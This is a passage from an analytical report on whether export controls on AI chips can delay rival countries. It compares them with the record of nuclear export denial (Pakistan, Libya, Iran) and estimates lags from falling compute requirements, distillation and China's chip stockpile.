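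The ICLE brief, which takes no side, comes closest to giving a figure. It says that controls could work if very powerful AI arrives within two or three years, but that China will probably have its own advanced chips if such AI takes ten years or more. Those periods are timelines for developing AI and replacing imports, not estimates of delay. Still, they suggest that the argument about substitutes allows for a window of several years, far longer than the "months" of the strongest sceptics.

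A made-up example shows how leaky controls could delay a chip buyer by only months. Suppose a company needs 100,000 H100e to train a certain model, starts with none, and trains the model as soon as it has enough. Without denial it can add 10,000 a month, and with denial it still gets 4,000 a month from smugglers, weaker legal chips and domestic factories.

| Compute needed for the model | Wait without denial | Wait with denial | Delay |
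|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100,000 H100e | 10 months | 25 months | 15 months |
| Falls fourfold a year | 5.4 months | 8.9 months | 3.5 months |

The second row uses Amodei's guess about the falling cost of a given capability. The company can train the model at the month t when

monthly supply × t = 100,000 × 4^(−t/12)

The controls leak equally and delay the company in both rows. Most of the difference between the rows comes from better methods, provided the company learns them as quickly as its rivals do. If the protected market also raises domestic production, the delay shrinks further.

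The example is about reaching one fixed capability. The sceptics' arguments are weaker on whether China can keep up with an advancing frontier, or on how many copies of a model it can run.

### What the critics would do instead

The critics disagree about policy. Huang wants to sell to China so that the world builds on American technology. Thompson would lift the controls on finished chips but tighten those on the machines that make them. This follows from the argument about substitutes, since selling the chips would take away Huawei's captive customers and restricting the machines would make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to improve. He also worries that a China cut off from TSMC would have less to lose from a war over Taiwan.

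Gupta and colleagues would put more effort into measurement. They want the American government to identify dangerous uses of AI, set tests for them, and train its own models on restricted hardware to see what Chinese developers could achieve.

Chatham House suggests adding limits on the compute used to train powerful models, restrictions on who can run them and at what scale, and checks on cloud customers, all coordinated with allies. It argues that an adversary would find it much harder to get round all three than one or two. This argument is hard to reconcile with dismissing chip controls entirely, because it assumes that making circumvention harder is worthwhile.

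Horowitz and Kahn prefer to build on existing institutions. Their models include the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for technologies already in wide use. They think an "IAEA for AI" would divert time and energy from this work. On export controls, they say the question is how to use the time gained, for example by investing to extend the lead or by winning more of the market.

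## How long denial delayed nuclear programmes

Supplier governments have restricted nuclear exports for about half a century, and several states have pursued the bomb despite these restrictions. Those states' histories give some idea of how long denial can delay a programme. But politics and mismanagement also slowed nuclear programmes, and it is rarely possible to tell from the records which obstacle caused a given delay.

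### The slowdown after 1970

Nuclear weapons projects have become slower and less likely to succeed. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, compared the projects that began before 1970 with those that began later:

| | Began before 1970 | Began since 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 7 | 10 |
| Projects that produced a bomb | 7 | 3 |
| Average time to the bomb, successful projects only | about 7 years | about 17 years |

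Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts only projects to which a country's leaders had clearly committed themselves. Hymans times each project until the first large explosion or, for Israel and Pakistan, until the country reportedly had usable but untested weapons. Iran is one of the ten later projects, and Hymans left its outcome open.

The later successes took about ten years longer on average, but this difference is not a reliable measure of the delay caused by denial. The later average covers only three projects, so moving the end date of one by six years would change it by two. It also leaves out failed projects, which hides part of the slowdown. The countries in the two groups were also very different.

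Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, thinks that last difference explains most of the slowdown and nonproliferation policy only part of it. Most of the early projects were in developed countries, where scientists could settle technical questions themselves, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Most of the later ones were in developing countries whose rulers relied on threats and rewards, and officials there learned to avoid attention. In Yugoslavia, thousands of scientists and engineers, many trained in Western laboratories, emigrated, and Tito's nuclear programme declined.

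Lack of money does not explain the pattern. According to Hymans, the states that built a bomb had an average income per head of $3,773 (in 1990 dollars) when they started, compared with $5,520 for those that failed. China was poor and isolated when it began in 1955, but it tested a device in 1964, three years ahead of its target. Hymans credits the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who protected his experts from political interference. Iraq had a large secret project that Western intelligence services missed until the 1991 Gulf War, but it spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade without producing any highly enriched uranium.

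Hymans also points out that the slowdown began in the 1970s, but inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, Pakistan and others could still buy important items from companies in Europe and elsewhere under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's early rules, before the Dual-Use List.

This is good evidence that denial did not cause the whole slowdown, but weaker evidence that it had no effect before 1990, because even poorly enforced controls can delay a buyer.

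### India and Pakistan

India launched its project for a "peaceful nuclear explosive" in 1964 and tested a device in 1974. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed later, so it cannot have delayed the test. India's ten years are a rough guide to how long a well-organised developing country needed when suppliers were still fairly relaxed.

India next tested in 1998, after more than two decades of supplier restrictions. The restrictions may have made its later work harder, but the 24 years between the tests do not measure any delay they caused, because a government that has already exploded one device can put off another test for political reasons.

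Pakistan is a better test because it met restrictions before it had a bomb. It began its weapons programme in 1972. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study for the US Congress, says that Pakistan had to give up trying to produce plutonium when outside help ended. It turned to enriching uranium, relying heavily on theft, smuggling and black-market deals.

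The central figure was A. Q. Khan, a scientist who learned about centrifuges while working in the Netherlands for URENCO, a European enrichment consortium, then stole the technology and took it home to Pakistan. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, an understanding in effect since 1960 was meant to guard against the spread of centrifuge technology but could not stop him.

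According to Koch (2014) in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, Pakistan first enriched uranium to a low level in 1978, produced highly enriched uranium in 1983, and had weapons that an aircraft could deliver by 1986. It began producing plutonium only in 1998, the year of its first nuclear tests.

Pakistan took 11 years to obtain the fissile material, 14 to have a usable weapon and 26 to test one. The 26-year figure is a poor measure of what denial achieved, because Pakistan had usable weapons long before the test. The date for plutonium is a better guide. Losing foreign help may have delayed Pakistan's plutonium by many years, but it delayed the bomb much less, because another route to fissile material was available.

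Political decisions also changed the pace. Koch's University of Michigan dissertation dates decisions to speed up Pakistan's programme to 1975 and 1977, and a decision to slow it down to 1989. By then Pakistani leaders thought they had enough to deter an attack, and they may also have wanted to reassure the United States. Governments usually make such decisions in secret, and the results appear months or years later. A slow period might therefore mean that a shipment never arrived, or that the government had chosen to slow down.

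### Libya and Iran

Khan later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1997 Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale enrichment plant, and it also received a bomb design from Khan's network. Muammar Qaddafi gave up the programme in 2003. When international inspectors came to remove the equipment, they found much of it still in its original packing crates.

Libya obtained the forbidden goods and its nuclear programme still failed, probably mainly because of the country's own weaknesses. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that analysts should not assume a state can make parts work just because it can buy them, and Hymans uses the case in the same way. Denial may have made Libya's weaknesses worse by depriving it of legal technical help. A smuggled kit is a poor substitute for an ordinary purchase, in which the supplier might install the plant, train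 the staff and replace broken parts.

Iran's programme dates from the mid-1980s. Iran too bought from Khan, but it took 25 years just to start accumulating uranium enriched to 20 per cent, which is below weapons grade. That is more than three times as long as the pre-1970 projects took, on average, to get a bomb.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to denial. Sabotage played some part, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment in 2010. Several Iranian nuclear scientists were assassinated. Hymans suspects that a key cause was the reluctance of Iran's best scientists to build a bomb for the country's clerical rulers, though he admits the evidence is circumstantial. He also thinks attacks can backfire. After one young chemical engineer was killed, students at leading universities reportedly switched to nuclear subjects.

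Official forecasts don't help much in estimating what Iran would have done without denial. In the 1990s most American and Israeli estimates were that Iran would get the bomb by 2000. The expected date then moved to 2005, then 2010, then 2015. In January 2013 Israeli intelligence said 2015 or 2016 at the earliest. Someone who took the first forecast as the date without denial would credit controls and sanctions with at least 15 years of delay. Hymans's simpler explanation is that the forecasters looked at equipment and ignored how badly the programme was run.

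### Breakout time

Public debate about Iran often concerns its breakout time, or how soon it could have the uranium for one weapon. This is a calculation about the next few months, and it depends on the uranium a state already has and the centrifuges it can run:

breakout time = (W − S) / C

W is the enrichment work needed to produce one significant quantity, the amount of material inspectors use as a planning figure for one weapon. S is the part of that work the state has already done on its stock of enriched uranium. C is the work its centrifuges can do in a month.

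The following example uses invented units, with W set at 120.

| Work already done on the stock (S) | Capacity per month (C) | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 months |
| 0 | 20 | 6 months |
| 90 | 10 | 3 months |
| 90 | 5 | 6 months |

A state that loses half its centrifuges but keeps a large stock, as in the last row, can still break out faster than one with twice as many centrifuges and no stock. Controls on centrifuge parts reduce only C, so shrinking the stock requires another measure, such as an agreement to ship it abroad.

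Iran's breakout time in 2026 therefore depends on how much enriched uranium it can still access and how many centrifuges it can operate. An estimate from an earlier year becomes wrong as soon as either changes. If inspectors cannot check both, the estimate should be a wide range. The calculation also leaves out any undiscovered plant.

Breakout time, the time a state would need to produce a weapon's worth of uranium, is a different measure from the delay caused by denial. A state may take 25 years to reach a breakout time of a few months. Export controls have most of their effect during those 25 years, while the state is trying to acquire enrichment machines.

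The calculation also ends once a country has the fissile material. Hymans warns against treating this as the same as having a weapon, and cites North Korea. American intelligence agencies thought it had built one or two weapons by the 1990s, partly because they assumed the work after producing plutonium was easy. Its first test, in 2006, largely failed, and Hymans says its second, in 2009, did not work properly either.

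### Building centrifuges without help

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former adviser to the US State Department, thinks that controls on technology no longer delay nuclear programmes much. He says a weapons programme in the 1950s needed the most advanced manufacturing tools available, but ordinary industry has long since surpassed those tools.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, once-secret American and British government studies, and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, according to *3 Questions*,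 an MIT News interview with Kemp. Some of them, such as Italy and Sweden, never built weapons. He adds that a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect.

If Kemp is right, denial since the 1980s may have delayed a capable state very little. Hymans objects to the wider idea that getting the bomb is now easy, calling it "proliferation determinism" in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. But Kemp agrees with Hymans that a state must know how to run a research programme, and he thinks Libya's institutions held it back. He also says that technical barriers can make institutional problems worse.

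His argument is mainly about whether a state can build centrifuges, but a state might take much longer to build them without help. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a study by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission. The study concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need help from others with more experience to do it quickly. Pakistan later got such help through theft and purchase.

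South Africa is another mixed case. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the country devised an enrichment method that relied less on imports than Pakistan's, yet still received secret foreign help. A state that can do without foreign suppliers may prefer to use them, presumably to save time. Denial removes some of that saving, but less of it as the technology becomes more common.

Kemp argues that because governments cannot control the technology forever, they should address the threats that lead states to want nuclear weapons and make having them less prestigious.

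### Programmes that never began

The cases so far are all states that tried to build a bomb. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that looking only at such states makes nonproliferation policy seem less effective than it is. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Miller finds that sanctions since then have failed to stop programmes already under way, but that the threat has discouraged other states from starting.

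Miller argues that leaders consider the likely punishment before they start a nuclear programme. A state that depends on the United States for trade or protection has a lot to lose and usually doesn't start one. The states that do are isolated and care less about sanctions, so American punishment rarely stops them. He supports this with a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions episodes and studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

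This also complicates Hymans's comparison. If the threat of sanctions removed well-connected countries from the later group, those that remained were probably worse at running large projects. Bad management could then be the immediate cause of the 17-year average, and sanctions could partly explain why so many of the remaining programmes were badly managed. Neither Hymans's averages nor Miller's argument shows how large this effect was.

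Miller's finding, however, concerns sanctions rather than denial. Sanctions cut off aid or trade to punish a state for seeking a bomb. The same governments often use both, but a country that gives up its programme for fear of losing American aid might still have been able to obtain centrifuges. His result is evidence for a broad nonproliferation policy, and supports export controls only to the extent that they add to the expected cost of a programme.

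Other research looks more directly at supplies. In a 2017 article, Miller summarises studies which found that states were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons if they received sensitive nuclear assistance or signed more civilian nuclear agreements. This suggests supplies matter, but states that already want a bomb may be more eager to sign such agreements. The research also has critics, including Hymans and Kemp.

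Miller's results in that article give another reason for caution. States with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons, and those with both kinds of programme were not significantly more likely to succeed. He suggests that civilian programmes bring in technical skills but also attract foreign intelligence agencies and make sanctions more costly. Trade in nuclear goods can therefore both help a weapons programme and expose it.

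### Why the benefit is hard to measure

The Office of Technology Assessment declined to estimate how much time export controls gain. It said controls could "buy valuable time" but were unlikely to stop a determined state in the long run. Free trade in the means of making weapons would make a bomb cheaper and quicker to get, but the Office said the size of the difference varies widely between countries and types of weapon.

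The effect of controls depends on the weapon, the buyer's industrial ability, how easily anyone else can supply the goods, and whether exporting countries cooperate and enforce their own rules. The Office thought that controls had the best chance of working against nuclear weapons, because making fissile material is difficult and costly. It expected them to work less well against biological weapons, because food and drug companies use much of the same equipment.

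Even countries that agree on a rule may disagree about what it forbids. Russia had promised to follow an international agreement on missile exports, but planned to sell India rocket motors and the technology to make them. Russia and India said the motors were suitable only for launching satellites. The United States said the sale broke the agreement because India also had a military missile programme. Similar disagreements can leave a gap in nuclear controls.

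Leaky controls still hinder buyers, and the Office gave several reasons. A buyer has to find a seller willing to break the rules, and may pay more. The seller may be able to supply only a few items when the programme needs hundreds. Spare parts and technical advice may be unavailable, and the buyer may have to use a more expensive production method. The discovery of one purchase can also alert exporting countries to the whole programme.

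Histories of weapons programmes usually give the date of a first test, but not the months that engineers spent looking for a denied part or making their own. Researchers would need a programme's internal records to add up that time, and they would still have to guess what the engineers would otherwise have done with it. A part that arrives six months late does not delay the programme if the reactor it belongs to will not be ready for another year.

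### Estimating the delay

The closest thing to a test is to compare Pakistan with China and India, two other developing countries that started earlier, before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed.

| Country | Began | Reached | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1955 | First test, 1964 | 9 |
| India | 1964 | First test, 1974 | 10 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Highly enriched uranium, 1983 | 11 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Weapons that aircraft could deliver, 1986 | 14 |

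Pakistan took one to five years longer than the others, depending on which date one uses. Hymans's averages give a similar figure. He thinks mismanagement accounts for most of a ten-year slowdown, so all nonproliferation efforts together, including inspections, sanctions and denial, would account for less than five years.

A reasonable estimate is that denial delayed a determined and ultimately successful state by roughly one to five years. This is inferred from a handful of cases and could be too high or too low. Kemp's argument implies that the delay may have been close to zero for a well-run programme that could build its own centrifuges. Pakistan may also have been slower than India for reasons unrelated to suppliers.

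Putting the delay at ten years would mean attributing the entire slowdown to denial, which is hard to defend given Hymans's evidence on management. The delay could still have been longer than ten years, because nuclear knowledge had spread by the 1970s and, without any restrictions, the later projects might have finished faster than the early ones did.

The range excludes Libya, whose programme failed, and Iran, whose outcome was still open when Hymans wrote. It also excludes the states that Miller believes never started a programme for fear of sanctions. If he is right, nonproliferation policy has its largest effect on these states, which have no start date from which to measure a delay.

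## Why the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling

A first uranium weapon takes as much material today as it did in 1980, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give an example from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Training a program to label the photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but $5 by 2021.

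How long a country short of chips must wait for a capability depends on how fast chips become cheaper, how fast methods improve, and how easily a late developer can copy an early one. Chip controls directly affect only the chips.

### Cheaper and faster chips

According to figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues, speed per dollar doubles about every two years. Speed itself grows faster, but the price of Nvidia's best new chips doubles about every five years, which cancels part of the gain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a slower estimate of about 1.3 times a year from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

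Gains in arithmetic speed overstate how much faster newer chips run some programs. The size and speed of the memory on Nvidia's chips double only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so a program that moves a lot of data cannot use all the extra arithmetic speed.

A country under chip controls gets less of this improvement, because it gains nothing from newer designs that the rules keep out of reach.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) pointed out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that gains from chips and better methods multiply. If compute per dollar grows 1.3 times a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold, the cost of that capability falls about fourfold a year (1.3 × 3 = 3.9). This matches the rate Amodei guessed in January 2025.

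### Better algorithms

A better algorithm can be a new model design, a better way of choosing the training text, or a way of keeping thousands of chips busy at once. One improvement was to change the balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculate that this alone cut the compute needed by the largest models of the time to between a quarter and a half of what it had been.

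Their study is the usual starting point for estimates of the yearly rate. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted the next word in standard bodies of text. They modelled the prediction error as

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants they fitted to the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. They then assumed that each passing year had the same effect as increasing N and D, and measured how fast that effect grew. The compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most writers round to 3. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and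 leaves out later stages, such as training a model to reason through problems.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a broader measure. They combined 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability score C and related it to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

k measures how much extra compute raises the score, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The central estimates were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, so the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

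The weak point is k. Measuring it requires groups of models that differ in size but share a training recipe, and the estimate uses only three such groups, all from Meta's Llama series. The Llama 2 models imply that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 4 each year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply a factor of 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the factor ranges from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50.

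Both studies are about how fast the leaders' methods improve, but a country short of chips cares more about how soon it can match an existing model with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher 2025), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures this directly. For each of 13 score levels on a widely used index of benchmarks, Scher listed every model that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model, then drew a trend line through them. On the median line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose, gave a factor of about 60 a year.

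Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, argued in the comments that these figures are too high. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training text. Newer reasoning models also work longer on each question, so running them uses up some of the compute saved in training. But Shah agreed that 3 is too low for catching up. For the year to September 2026, he forecast a 13-fold fall in the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model, while Scher forecast a 20-fold fall.

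| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64, after a later revision |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models at the frontier, without distillation | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI newsletter | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up, with distillation | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |

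The newsletter in the table is Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives its author's own view. The author, who helped produce some of the earlier estimates, says the best guess of 10 might change from day to day. One criticism of the 2024 study is that it assumed every developer had equally good methods at any given time. If that assumption is wrong, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated, or substantially faster.

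Newer work has not narrowed the range much. *The Closing Window* (2026) estimates that the computing power needed falls 3- to 60-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still relies partly on the 8.4-month halving time. For a country trying to match an existing model, a 10- to 20-fold fall each year seems the most reasonable estimate, but the evidence for it is thin, and tuning to benchmarks probably biases it upwards.

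### Copying the leader

Part of the difference between 6 and 60 comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This saves compute because a model learns more from those outputs than from ordinary web text. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate to measure the compute that a capability really requires. Scher included them, reasoning that a country catching up will use whatever models exist.

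The 3 per cent figure counts only the compute used for the smaller model and leaves out the compute that went into the teacher. This understates the total compute used worldwide, but the saving is real for a state under denial, because a foreign company has already paid for the teacher.

A developer that has trained only small models can use distillation to reach an existing capability with less computing power, but distillation alone does not get it past the teacher model. A country that depends on distillation therefore stays behind the leader, as the hypothetical state B did.

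American critics, including Feith, accuse Chinese companies of relying on distillation. An Epoch AI writer thinks heavy distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less compute. But the writer also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that distillation does not fully explain how Chinese models have caught up. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, public information often does not show whether a developer distilled a model.

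The leaders' most obvious defence against distillation is to restrict who can query their models. Scher notes a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. Chip controls don't stop distillation, and may make it more attractive by making the alternative harder.

Open weights, the published parameters of a trained model, remove the need for others to train their own. Pilz and colleagues point out that releases such as Meta's publication of Llama 2 in July 2023 are irreversible. How long others wait for a capability then depends on when a developer chooses to release a model with it, and on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Thieves could also avoid training by stealing a closed model's weights, which Pilz and colleagues expect competitors and hostile states to attempt.

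### How long a shortfall lasts

The calculations below compare a fixed requirement with a falling one to show how the decline affects the value of denial. They are simple illustrations, not published forecasts.

Suppose a state needs a quantity Q of fissile material and produces r a year. The wait is

wait = Q / r

If Q is 25 kilograms and r is 25 kilograms a year, the wait is one year. If denial cuts production tenfold, to 2.5 kilograms a year, the wait becomes ten years. Another tenfold cut makes it a hundred years.

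Now suppose that the leading country has just trained a new model, and that a second country has only 1/k of the compute that the model required. The second country's stock of chips never grows, but the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the requirement has fallen by g^t, and the second country can train the model when that equals k:

g^t = k, so t = ln k / ln g

This gives the following waits, in months:

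| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | A quarter of the compute (k = 4) | A tenth (k = 10) | A hundredth (k = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 times | 9 | 15 | 31 |
| 16 times | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 times | 4 | 7 | 13 |

A tenfold cut in uranium production adds nine years to a one-year wait, and a second tenfold cut adds ninety more. For AI, each tenfold cut in compute adds the same number of months, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If it falls 16-fold a year, a government that cuts its rival from a tenth of the leader's compute to a hundredth gains only ten more months, and doing so probably takes much more enforcement.

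The same logarithm makes leaks less damaging. If smugglers double the second country's compute, its wait shortens by ln 2 / ln g, which is about seven and a half months when g is 3 and three months when g is 16. Imperfect controls therefore still achieve much of what perfect ones would, which helps the case for denial, but critics can equally say that even perfect controls would achieve little.

The wait equals the delay only if the second country would otherwise have trained the model at the same time as the leader.

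### Keeping up with a moving leader

The table describes one capability at one moment, but by the time the second country has matched a model, the leader has trained better ones. To find the lag, one has to count the leader's growth too. The leader's effective compute, meaning its real compute multiplied by the improvement in its methods, grows each year by

G = c × g

where c is the growth in real compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts c at about 5 for the largest training runs. With g at 3, G would be 15. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives 10 as the lower end of published estimates for the overall rate.

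If the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's and stays at 1/k of it, the lag is steady. The follower is where the leader was L years ago, when the leader's effective compute was smaller by a factor of G^L. Setting G^L equal to k gives

lag = ln k / ln G

If the follower's chips never increase, only better methods raise its effective compute, which grows by g a year while the leader's grows by G. The lag then lengthens every year by

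1 − ln g / ln G years

For a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, the lags in months are:

| Leader's yearly growth (G) | Lag at the start | After three years, if the follower's compute grows equally fast | After three years, if it stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (5 × 3) | 10 | 10 | 32 |
| 30 (5 × 6) | 8 | 8 | 25 |
| 50 (5 × 10) | 7 | 7 | 22 |

The rates of 16 and 60 do not belong in this table because they include savings from distillation, and the leader has no stronger model to distill.

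Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics is about the last two columns. A critic who thinks China will keep adding compute nearly as fast as the United States expects a lag of well under a year. A supporter who thinks controls can stop China's compute from growing expects the lag to keep increasing, to two years or more. They can expect these different lags even if they agree about algorithms.

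The figures in the last column also hold only if the leader keeps building. If c falls to 1, then G equals g and a follower with flat compute stops losing ground. This is a real possibility because, according to an Epoch AI article, capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

### Whether the savings reach a country short of chips

The formulas assume that the second country has the same improvements in method as the leader. This is a fair assumption for ideas in published papers, but the leading companies publish less than they used to. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think these methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs, when somebody leaks them or when another company works them out independently.

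In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of shared and private methods. They used statistics to split differences in test scores among 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 into the effects of compute, release date, developer and individual model. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times more effective between the first and last parts of that period, or roughly 3.5 times a year. Private techniques also mattered a great deal. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold, and shared and private improvements contributed about equally.

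A country that received only the shared half of such a gain would wait twice as long, because halving the gain on the formula's logarithmic scale means replacing g with its square root. If the full gain cuts the compute needed sixfold a year, a country with a tenth of the compute would wait 31 months instead of 15.

That is probably too pessimistic for China, whose companies also invent methods. Whether denial hampers them depends on how much compute such invention takes. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind the original experiments for each. A team with only eight H100s could have developed about half of them, as could a team with only the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine needed a negligible number of operations,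 because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts, later tests on large models, and the work of companies that keep their methods secret. Those later tests matter because a method that works on a small model often disappoints on a big one, as Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would presumably run smaller experiments and stop bad ones sooner, so the published figures may exceed what the work required.

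The compute used to develop new methods is also rising, by about 2.5 times a year in the cases that used a significant amount. On that trend, developing a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. That would be a serious obstacle for a university but a small one for China, if the CSIS forecast of 4.6 million Chinese AI chips by the end of 2025 was roughly right.

A more serious problem for the formulas is that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current chatbots, with an older design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older design for the same result at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 operations, all the improvements together would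 cut the compute needed by a factor of more than 20,000. That last figure is an extrapolation, because the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of that size.

If the pattern holds, a country with few chips benefits less from the same discovery. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which better algorithms improve a model only up to a limit set by its training compute. Once a developer reaches that limit, further discoveries don't help until it gets more chips. In that case, a country whose compute stays flat might never match some models, and the estimated waits of 7 to 25 months would be wrong.

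The 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found is evidence against the extreme version, because it came from models that shrank. Better data may explain part of the fall. An Epoch AI writer thinks improved training data accounts for much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress, and doubts that new designs alone could explain the million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 that a rate of 10 times a year would imply. Developers clean web text, choose better mixtures of data and have stronger models write examples. They also spend billions of dollars on data, which a country short of chips can do just as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that researchers who expected a long chip shortage would look for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

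### The leader gains as well

Falling requirements do not by themselves help a follower overtake the leader. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of the same improvement. The access effect lets more developers reach a given capability because it costs less. The performance effect, which Amodei relies on, lets developers build a better model with the same budget, including the developer with the largest budget. The leader therefore reaches each new capability first, even as older ones spread.

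Mertens and colleagues found that growth in compute was enough to account for the whole rise in the score at the frontier. The best model in their first period was Llama 2 70B, and the best in their last was GPT-4.5, which took about 5,000 times as much compute. Some of the compute figures for secret models are outside estimates, but the main result held when the researchers removed them. The main analysis also excludes reasoning models. When the researchers included them, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on compute.

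The access effect matters most when the concern is a particular dangerous capability, whoever has it. *The Closing Window* warns that compute controls would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. In the simple formula, going from 100,000 chips to one chip of the same kind takes about ten and a half years when g is 3, six and a half when it is 6, and four when it is 16. The trend is unreliable over that distance, especially if the best methods only work well at large scale. But it gives an idea of how long a control aimed at small groups could last, which is much longer than a state with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to wait.

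Followers can catch up if extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, spending more improved them very little, and everyone else caught up. But in direct contests such as financial trading, a slightly better model can take most of the profit. An eight-month lag might make no difference to a country's hospitals but a large difference to its code-breakers.

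## Stockpiled and smuggled chips

A country that loses access to new chips can still use the ones it owns, and smugglers may bring it more. China has a large stock of chips from lawful purchases and smuggling. It made most of its lawful purchases after the American controls began, and smuggled chips may now supply more compute than lawful imports do.

### Lawful purchases between the rules

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the foreign AI chips that Chinese customers had bought legally, mainly from Epoch AI's data.

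| Chip | When buyers in China could get it | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | Until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | After October 2023 | 32,500 | 22,000 |
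| Total | | 1.97 million | 463,000 |

The total is probably between 395,000 and 570,000 H100e. The A100 figure is the least reliable, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and analysts have to guess China's share. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so those sales are easier to trace.

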